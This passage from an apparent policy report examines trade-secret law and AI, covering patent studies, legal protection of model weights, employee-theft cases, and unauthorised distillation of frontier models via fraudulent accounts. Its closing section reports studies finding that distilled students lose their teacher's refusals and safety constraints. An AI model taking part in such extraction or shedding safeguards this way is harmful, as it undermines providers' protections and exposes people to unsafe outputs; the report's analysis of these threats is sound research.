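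After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Patents on distant but related technologies became more alike, while nearly identical ones became less common, which suggests that inventors borrowed more ideas and duplicated less of one another's work. In *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, Baruffaldi and Simeth also found that citations increased when they compared patents on either side of the cut-off date.

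Hegde and colleagues found that firms spent more on R&D after patent information began to be published earlier, even though this could have helped their competitors. Spending rose by 4 percent for each standard deviation of greater exposure to slow patent grants, which had previously kept the information hidden. This supports disclosure, but the inventors could still expect patents. A company that publishes a trade secret gets no such protection, so the result doesn't show how much research firms would do if they had to reveal unprotected methods.

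During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The orders covered about one in 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them together in November 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these differences in the length of secrecy and compares secret patents with others of the same type and year.

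Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The 1940 patents stayed secret longer, which seems to have reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, perhaps because they could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers.

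The orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms that received many orders were less likely to patent in the affected fields afterwards. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company at the time. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents.

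These orders were much harsher than ordinary trade-secret law. A company that keeps its own secret can still sell products made with it, whereas the recipient of a secrecy order often couldn't sell the invention and had to wait for the patent. So the loss of interest in affected fields probably had more to do with taking away inventors' rewards than with secrecy. The missing citations are better evidence of secrecy's effects, although later inventors had lost the chance to examine products as well as to read the patents.

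The policy did slow the spread of secret inventions. New terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended. If a technology is dangerous, delaying its spread by several years may be worth some lost innovation.

### Secret recipes in the oil fields

The most direct evidence on trade secrets comes from fracking, in which companies force fluid into rock to release oil and gas. The recipe for the fluid affects how much comes out. Several US states make companies list their ingredients, except for those they can justify as trade secrets. Researchers can count the secret ingredients without knowing what they are.

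Cunningham and Kapacinskaite studied about 47,500 wells from 2014 to 2018, before and after Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The act let owners of trade secrets sue in federal court under a national law. This made the most difference in states where protection had been weak. In those states, the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient started at 25 percent and rose by 22 percentage points relative to the other states.

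The companies openly introduced more new ingredients, which is the opposite of what we would expect if secrecy were replacing disclosure. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite also found no sign that the companies switched from patents to secrets. The companies began using secret ingredients from categories they hadn't drawn on before, mostly after about a year, which looks more like new development than reclassifying existing recipes as secret.

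Companies also bought more secret ingredients from outside suppliers after the act. Before then, they had reason to fear that a partner would leak a valuable recipe, and one chief executive complained that "Our trade secrets are constantly getting passed around." Kapacinskaite argues in INSEAD Knowledge's *Want More Innovation?* that better legal protection can therefore increase sharing between firms. This sharing is narrower than publication, because a supplier who provides a secret ingredient under contract helps only that customer.

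This result has several limitations. The only states with weak protection were Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania. Most of the companies already patented little, so they had few patents to give up. Wells with secret ingredients produced more on average, but the act had no clear additional effect on productivity. Two and a half years may also be too little time for a shortage of shared knowledge to appear.

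*Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?* (Hussinger, 2026) covers a broader group of 7,590 publicly listed US firms from 2011 to 2023. After the act, firms became more likely to mention trade secrets in their annual reports, and the increase was greater in industries that had already relied on them. First-time mentions rose most in manufacturing industries that spend heavily on research. Patent applications didn't change significantly.

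Mentions of trade secrets in annual reports are a weak measure of secrecy, because a company might add them on its lawyers' advice without hiding anything new. Still, neither study of the federal act found the drop in patenting that followed the state laws. Most states had already strengthened their protection by the time the act passed in 2016, so firms that wanted to switch from patents to secrets may have done so long before.

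### Secrets that leave with the staff

Employees take a lot of technical knowledge with them when they change jobs. Employers have two legal ways to slow this down, apart from suing over a secret that someone has actually taken. One is a non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for some period. The other is the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court keep a former employee out of a new job that they couldn't do without using the old employer's secrets, even if they never signed a non-compete.

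In the best-known case, a PepsiCo manager named William Redmond took a job at a rival drinks company in 1994. He had no non-compete agreement and had promised his new employer not to reveal anyone's secrets. A court still kept him out of the job for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions there without drawing on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans.

Courts in several other states accepted the doctrine in the following years. *Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) compared inventors in those states with inventors elsewhere, using patents from 1976 to 2003. The doctrine reduced an inventor's output, measured as patents weighted by how often later patents cited them, by 4 to 6 percent.

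Contigiani and colleagues favour the explanation that inventors who can't credibly threaten to join a competitor gain less from doing impressive work. In line with this, inventors in discrete technologies shifted towards inventions with uses in many fields, which could appeal to employers that the doctrine didn't put off limits. Another possible explanation is that people who can't change jobs don't mix ideas from different companies, but the study found no fall in the number of unusual combinations of technologies in the patents.

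Part of the decline may not be real, though. Contigiani and colleagues assumed that firms making discrete technologies rarely keep inventions secret instead of patenting them, so a fall in the quality of their patents must reflect worse inventions. Ganglmair and Reimers later found this shift to secrecy in exactly those technologies. Inventors may have been just as productive while their employers kept the best inventions secret.

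California refuses to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements, and a court there rejected inevitable disclosure in 1944. Many people credit the resulting freedom to change jobs for Silicon Valley's success, but there is better evidence that non-competes reduce job moves than that they affect innovation. Contigiani and colleagues cite research on Michigan, where technical staff changed employers less after the state unexpectedly began enforcing non-competes. They say studies of these agreements haven't clearly established an effect on innovation. Their own result held when they excluded inventors from California, so it isn't a test of California's approach.

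Several leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in California. A researcher there can generally leave one developer and immediately join a competitor or found a new one, as a group of former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic in 2021. It's hard to measure how quickly researchers carry ideas between companies, because neither employer wants to reveal what a new hire brought.

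A rough calculation suggests that a training method could reach a rival quickly when employees change jobs. Suppose 20 people understand the method and each has a 10 percent chance of moving to a rival in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will go that year is 88 percent. If only five people understand the method, the chance is 41 percent. The inputs are invented, but the comparison shows why a developer worried about leaks would tell fewer of its staff how its methods work. That could slow its research and leave fewer people able to notice a safety problem.

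A researcher who changes employers can't lawfully hand over a secret but can use general skill and experience, and the line between the two is blurry. A New York court observed in 1911 that the law can't make someone who changes employers "wipe clean the slate of his memory." A researcher who knows that an expensive approach failed will avoid it, even without intending to reveal anything.

Since Californian developers can't use non-competes to stop employees from joining rivals, they depend more on suing over what employees take with them, as xAI has done in its dispute with OpenAI. *Secrecy and Patents* found that state trade-secret statutes reduced patenting more at companies facing weak enforcement of non-competes. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found a similar pattern for secret ingredients in fracking, though they advise caution because their study covers so few states. Both results suggest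 that a change in trade-secret law would affect Californian AI developers more than the average American company.

### Visible behaviour and hidden training

Competitors can test a deployed AI model on thousands of problems, but they can see little of how it was trained. They can measure how often it fails to refuse dangerous requests, for example, without learning how the developer trained it to refuse.

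Rivals therefore learn from a successful model what is possible, but not how to do it. Knowing what is possible is valuable because a company will spend more readily on a problem once it knows that someone has solved it. To learn how, rivals must either hire people who know or repeat the work, which may use a great deal of computing power. The patent-publication studies suggest that disclosure reduces this kind of duplication.

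The state-law studies don't show whether a stronger law would make AI developers more secretive. They measured firms that gave up patents, but AI developers already keep most of their training methods out of the patent system. Developers might instead publish fewer research papers and technical reports, which none of these studies measured. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind has recently become more secretive, according to INSEAD Knowledge, but the federal act had been in force for years by then, so competition is a more likely cause than the law.

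The incentive argument is also inconclusive for AI. Ganglmair and Reimers's simulation supports stronger protection where research is expensive, as it is for frontier models. But they also expect the extra investment to outweigh the lost disclosure most easily in industries with little follow-on innovation, and AI has a great deal. Developers already spend enormous sums under current law, so stronger law would probably add little incentive to invest. The case for it therefore rests mainly on preventing theft and letting developers share secrets with partners they don't fully trust.

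## Which legal rights protect model weights

The case for stronger trade-secret law depends partly on whether developers have a better legal way to protect weights, and they mostly don't. US copyright probably doesn't cover weights, patents cover methods but not the numbers they produce, and the EU database right is open only to European developers and unlikely to apply. Trade-secret law does cover weights, but only while they stay secret. Developers can also use contracts, though these may offer less protection than they appear to.

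### Copyright

Copyright would suit developers well because it lasts for decades, survives publication and applies to people who never agreed to a licence. But developers face two obstacles in US law.

Copyright requires a human author, which model weights may lack. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that training a model is similar, because engineers choose the data and settings but the training algorithm sets the billions of individual weights. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. That case concerned a picture supposedly made by a machine alone, so it doesn't settle how much human control over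 training would be enough.

The other obstacle is that copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Each weight is there because it helps the model turn inputs into useful outputs, and nobody chose it to express anything.

The best argument that copyright protects weights compares them to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and another program translates it into object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs. American courts have treated copying object code as infringement since the 1980s, even though people can't read it. Weights are also unreadable, and someone who takes a model copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a person wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

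That reply is persuasive unless a court decides that directing the training is itself authorship. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises this possibility for European law, but notes that the people directing the training often can't predict or interpret the result. It describes the weights' technical function as the harder obstacle to copyright. The EU's Court of Justice has held that expression isn't original when its technical function dictates it, and a weight can be expressed only as a number.

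Developers might try to get around these problems by claiming copyright in something connected to the weights. A carefully selected training dataset could qualify as a compilation, but collecting everything available on the web isn't creative enough, and the weights don't resemble the dataset anyway. A developer could argue that the weights contain stored copies of works it owns, but authors suing AI companies make much the same argument about their own works. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs the model, but this helps little because other software can usually run the same weights.

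After unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting them. It gave up as the copies spread and people began contesting the notices, which left open whether copyright protects model weights.

### The EU database right

To qualify for the EU database right, weights would have to be a collection of independent items, arranged systematically and individually accessible. The arrangement requirement is the easiest to meet, since every weight has a fixed position in the file and software can look it up.

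Independence is much harder to show for model weights. The Court of Justice has said that items are independent if people can separate them without affecting their value. A football fixture list meets this test because the date of one match is still useful without the rest. A single weight, such as 0.0173, conveys nothing useful on its own.

Wolters Kluwer's article nevertheless argues that weights may qualify as a database. It relies on a later ruling that a topographical map can be a database, in which the court said to consider the value of extracted information to anyone interested in it. The comparison seems weak, because a point copied from a map still shows where something is, whereas a weight works only in combination with the others.

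The developer would also need to have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. Money spent creating them doesn't count, and training looks a lot like creating weights. Wolters Kluwer's article suggests that training might count as presenting information because it structures what is already in the data. Less plausibly, it also suggests that weights, being numbers, exist before training and the developer merely collects them. Any figure a company produces existed beforehand in that sense, so this argument would eliminate the court's distinction between obtaining and creating.

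If a court accepted the argument, the right would be quite powerful. Retraining might start a new 15-year term, and the owner could control altered versions that kept a substantial part of the original, even if their makers had never accepted a licence. However, only makers based in the EU can hold the right. It might help a French developer such as Mistral, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

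### Patents

A developer can patent a training method if it is technical enough. The US Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* led courts and examiners to reject more software patents as abstract ideas. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, reported that the US patent office had initially rejected more than 90 percent of AI-related applications in the preceding years. Applicants can amend their claims and try again, so the share that ultimately failed was presumably lower.

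Even a valid patent on a training method would do little to protect the weights. A thief can run a stolen model without training it, and so may never use the patented method. As with other patented processes, the developer also can't easily tell whether rivals who have read the patent are using the method.

The US government still issues secrecy orders like the wartime ones, and 5,792 patent applications were under them in 2018, according to Calvin and Leung. But the inventor doesn't get a patent while the order is in force, so a developer can't use one to have both secrecy and a patent.

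### Trade secrets

Weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, provided the developer controls who can get the file.

| Requirement | Weights behind an interface | Weights on a cloud provider's computers | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not generally known | Yes, as customers receive only outputs | Yes, if the provider must keep them confidential | No |
| Valuable because secret | Yes, as rivals must train their own model | Yes | No, since rivals already have them |
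| Reasonable steps to keep them secret | Restricted access, encryption and monitoring | The same, plus a confidentiality agreement and checks on the provider | None, as the developer chose to release them |

Customers who use a model through an interface may still be able to learn something about its internals. Henderson and Lemley cite research that recovered the exact values in certain layers of closed models by analysing their outputs. Trade-secret law permits this kind of reverse engineering, but US courts disagree about whether a developer's terms can forbid it. The recovered layers aren't enough to run the whole model. Distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

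Many developers run their models on another company's computers. Sharing a trade secret in confidence doesn't end its legal protection, so an employee of the cloud provider who copied the weights without permission would be misappropriating them. But if the developer left the weights in online storage that anyone with a link could open, a court might find that it hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and the developer could lose its claim against a thief. A court would probably also expect more precautions for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce than for a list of customers.

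A leak can end trade secret protection for model weights, just as publication does, because weights that have spread across the internet are generally known. The person who leaked them remains liable. A company that publishes its weights may still have trade secrets in its data, code and methods.

### Can terms of use fill the gap?

Developers attach to their models terms that ban harmful uses such as fraud and impersonation. Many also forbid customers from using the outputs to train competing models. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms.

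The argument starts with copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so a normal software licence can grant permission on conditions, and the owner can sue for infringement if someone breaks them. But if there is no copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer can't enforce conditions by withdrawing it. The outputs have the same problem, because they usually have no human author and developers tend to disclaim ownership of them or assign any rights to the user.

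That leaves a claim for breach of contract. Contract law is state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that has no copyright, because otherwise a company could use its contract terms to restrict facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone to use.

Courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago reasoned that contract rights aren't equivalent to copyright, because a contract binds only the people who make it, while copyright binds everyone. Many courts follow that decision. The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, holding that copyright law preempted a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which didn't own the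 lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge rejected the social network X's claims against a company that collected and sold public posts from the site. One reason was that X's terms would have let it exclude people from posts it didn't own and would have overridden fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

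Henderson and Lemley think a developer that bans customers from training rival models on its outputs is in almost the same position as Genius, because it wants to control copying of material it doesn't own. Courts are more likely to enforce a ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code, because its purpose is to prevent harm rather than control copying.

Even an enforceable term binds only those who agreed to it. If someone downloads an open-weight model, accepts the licence and uploads a copy elsewhere without the terms, the developer may have a contract claim against the uploader but none against the people who download that copy.

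There are some good replies to this argument. Most of the leading American developers are in California, and Henderson and Lemley say only that the appeals court covering California "perhaps" rejects *ProCD*. The decision against X came from a trial judge, so other judges don't have to follow it. Genius and X had also put their material on public web pages. A customer who creates an account and clicks to accept the terms makes a clearer agreement, in return for access that the developer could have refused. Henderson and Lemley accept that such agreements are generally valid contracts, and that a promise to pay is less likely to be preempted.

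A developer that keeps its weights private can often enforce its terms without a court by banning users. In 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A ban only works if the company notices the misuse, and the banned user may open another account, but it doesn't depend on copyright. Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore much more damaging for developers of open-weight models, who have no account to close.

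Henderson and Lemley don't regard weak terms as entirely bad, because terms can also discourage safety research. While researchers were testing whether image models would reproduce copyrighted material, the image-generation company Midjourney threatened to pursue users who knowingly infringed copyright. It removed the threat after researchers complained. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly. A statute has a clear advantage for preventing misuse because it also covers people who never accepted a licence.

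### When employees take secrets with them

Trade-secret law gives developers their strongest claim, but they still have to prove it. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its chatbot, Grok, to bring to OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other confidential information.

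Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. The Daily Journal quotes her as accepting that Li and another employee had moved source code onto their personal devices. However, xAI offered no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do it.

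xAI tried again in March with more detail about how OpenAI had recruited Li. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June, without letting xAI amend its complaint again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she regarded asking Li about past projects as a routine part of hiring. If that counted as encouraging theft, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked a candidate about previous work. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

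xAI's lawyers had complained that they couldn't get evidence of encouragement until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. This is a real difficulty. If the hiring company did encourage a theft, the proof would probably be in its private messages, but the former employer needs some evidence before a court will make the company hand those messages over. Letting every such case through would have costs too. A developer could use lawsuits to search a rival's files, or to scare rivals away from hiring its staff.

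If the case had continued, xAI would have faced the question of how to prove that a competitor actually used a stolen secret. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the thorniest questions in such cases.

The difficulty of proving copying depends on what someone took. If a rival runs stolen weights, an expert with access to both sets of weights can compare them. Light retraining would change the weights but probably leave them suspiciously similar. Copied source code may contain the original's quirks and mistakes.

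A training method is much harder to trace. Suppose an engineer remembers that a particular mix of data improves a model's mathematics, and the new employer's next model is better at mathematics. The engineer may have passed on the secret, but the company may also have found the mix independently, used a different one or trained for longer. Lawyers couldn't tell which from the finished weights, so they would need the company's training logs, code history and messages. Even these might not help if the engineer only steered colleagues away from an experiment that had failed at the old employer.

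### The Ding case

Prosecutors don't necessarily have to prove that a defendant used stolen trade secrets, as the case of former Google engineer Linwei Ding illustrates. In 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was recruiting him, Ding began copying what became thousands of pages about the chips, hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports his lawyer's argument that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. A jury still convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

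On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. Espionage required proof that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and Chhabria found too little evidence of that, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors had linked Ding to Chinese companies rather than to the state.

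Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to him (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

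A prison sentence and a criminal record will deter some employees. But a year in prison may not deter someone who expects a stolen model to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and it is even less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service whose officers will never appear in an American court. Punishing the thief also can't recover a file that has already reached someone else.

### Why AI companies patented what they gave away

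In the 2010s, large technology companies accumulated patents on AI methods while publishing much of their research and code. Calvin and Leung attributed this to two kinds of competitive pressure.

Companies obtained patents mainly so that they could countersue, a standoff that a Google patent lawyer compared to "mutually assured destruction." The companies remembered the smartphone patent wars, when Apple and Google each spent more on patent litigation than on research and development in 2011. In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, while continuing to collect patents themselves.

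Companies had other reasons to publish, such as recruiting leading researchers, who wanted to share their work. Apple relaxed its secrecy in 2017 after struggling to hire them. Free tools could also bring in paying customers. Google, for example, hoped developers who used its free TensorFlow software would rent its computers to run it. A company could pursue both aims by publishing code under a licence that let people use its patents but limited what competitors could do with them.

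Calvin and Leung described three paths that AI might take from there, which they called "illustrative rather than predictive":

- Open research continues, because nobody wants to start a patent war and researchers still insist on publishing.
- Someone does start one, perhaps a struggling company with many patents, or a firm that makes no products and so needn't fear a countersuit. Developers then publish less, partly because a paper could help a rival prove infringement.
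- Developers form patent pools, in which members license their patents to one another. A pool could require members to follow shared ethical standards, for instance by refusing to license makers of autonomous weapons, though competition law would limit such agreements.

The second path came closest to what happened, but only in the part about secrecy. Leading developers now withhold far more about their training methods than they did in 2020, more because of competition than fear of patent suits. The prominent disputes between xAI and OpenAI and over Ding's files were about trade secrets. Part of the first path also happened, since some developers still publish weights and research.

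Calvin and Leung didn't investigate trade secrets, which later became the main form of protection, because information about them was so hard to get. This omission affects their explanation of openness. A company could publish research papers and still hold back the data, settings and failed experiments that a rival would need to match its best model. Companies may therefore have given away less through some of their openness in the 2010s than it appeared, and they had more to lose from publishing once large models became valuable products.

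### What keeps weights private in practice

The main protection for a closed model is that outsiders can't get the weights file. The developer limits which employees can reach the weights, watches for unusual copying, and gives customers only the model's outputs. It can also close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. These measures work even if no one has decided whether weights are a creative work or a database.

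The law supports these measures by exposing employees and business partners to penalties and by giving the developer a claim against a rival that knowingly accepts stolen weights. It also gives the developer a legal reason to invest in security. But a lawsuit usually starts after the copying, and the xAI case suggests that it may fail even when employees did copy files.

Developers rely on secrecy to protect their weights, so publishing them gives up nearly all of that protection. They have no right comparable to a drug patent, which lets a company publish a formula and still stop competitors from selling the drug. A developer that wants outside researchers to examine its weights without letting rivals have them must therefore give the researchers private access and trust them to keep the file safe.

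## Copying a model through its outputs: distillation

Rivals can learn from a model even if its weights are private, because every customer receives its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights, code or data.

### How it works

A developer that wants its model to write better software can send thousands of programming tasks to a stronger model and save the answers. It can then discard the bad ones, perhaps by running the code to see whether it works, and train its own model on the rest.

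Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. During training, the student reads a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

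Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to each token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

The original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, uses more information. If the developer can see the probability p that the teacher gives to every possible next token w, it can instead minimise

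L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

at each step. Say the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A saved answer contains only one of them, but the full list shows that another was a reasonable alternative. Hinton and his colleagues also flattened both sets of probabilities, so that the student learned more from the unlikely tokens.

Companies that sell access to a model don't give customers this full list. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, therefore describes today's distillation as training on synthetic data. Developers also use stronger models to clean their training data and to grade a student model's own attempts at a problem, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

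Most distillation is routine. Quanta Magazine reports that developers distilled Google's language model BERT into the smaller, cheaper DistilBERT, and that Google, OpenAI and Amazon now sell distillation as a service. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) found that small distilled models perform better for the computing power they need.

The disputed cases use the same training process without the provider's permission. CNAS uses "adversarial distillation" only for unauthorised extraction that benefits a foreign adversary. That definition excludes one American company secretly distilling another's model, although the victim might lose just as much.

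### What the student learns

The Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, the harder of which is AIME, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights in use at a time | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
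| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student nearly matches R1 on MATH but scores more than 20 points lower on the other two tests. A narrow skill seems to fit into a small model much more easily than broad ability does. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse at recalling facts.

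Student models learn more when their training data shows how the teacher model reached its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, but providers usually show customers only a summary. The Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of this on a benchmark of real software bugs. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent.

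Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that builders of fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said the companies mostly sought Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek.

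In an April memo, the White House accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry called this slander, according to *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, 4o4-ai's summary of an Ars Technica report.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

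Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and those two American models came out in August and September. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but not for the original R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3.

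These problems cast more doubt on how much the companies gained from distilling American models than on whether they did so. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University in Shanghai as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

### How much a follower gains

Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them from MiniMax and Moonshot. His own team used about 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training its Olmo 3 model, so the reported total was enough to make a real difference. He considers DeepSeek's share too small to matter.

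Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a company match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. For example, Olmo 3 beat similar open models while training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques used.

Even if distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, that may not be enough to close the gap with the leader. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power and distillation makes it three times as efficient, the leader still has more than three times as much effective computing power.

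Distillation also helps less with the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training algorithm rewards its successes, so most of the computing goes to the model's own attempts. Beren (2026) says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for this stage, and that the big improvements come afterwards. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, so he has direct experience of the practice and a reason to play it down. Lambert also expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

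Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their computing power on research and development other than final training runs. If copying replaced research, followers like these would spend most of it on the final runs. But Epoch AI had data on only three companies and called the result inconclusive.

CNAS believes distillation brings large gains, arguing that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't bother with it otherwise. That is reasonable, but distillation is so cheap that even a modest gain would justify it. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the gain directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models do best on science and coding, which may be because these skills are easy to distil or because developers concentrated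 on them for their usefulness.

It is harder still to say how many months distillation saves. The three security agencies claim "significantly shorter" development times but give no figures. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower whose speed is a + δG, where a is the progress it makes through its own research, G is its distance behind the leader and δ is how readily the leader's advances spread. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. Catching up then takes longer than the original lead by a factor of

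(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is δG/a at the moment the leader stops. A follower that starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up has a factor of 2, which makes u about 3.9. The leader's advances would then account for 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's initial speed. Starting leads of four and eight months give 94 and 58 percent.

Those percentages depend on a forecasting group's guess that catching up would take about 12 months. They also cover every way that advances spread, including published papers and staff who change employers, so distillation must account for only part of the total. We can't tell from the model how large that part is.

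### Do safeguards survive?

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Filters and account bans certainly don't carry over, because they are separate from the model. Refusals could, because they are part of the teacher's behaviour, but a developer who asks the teacher only about software will collect hardly any refusals for the student to imitate.

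*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that simple distillation to improve reasoning systematically weakened safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students trained on answers to harmless requests became more likely to comply with harmful ones. These experiments used a light form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged, so full training may have a larger or smaller effect. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe.

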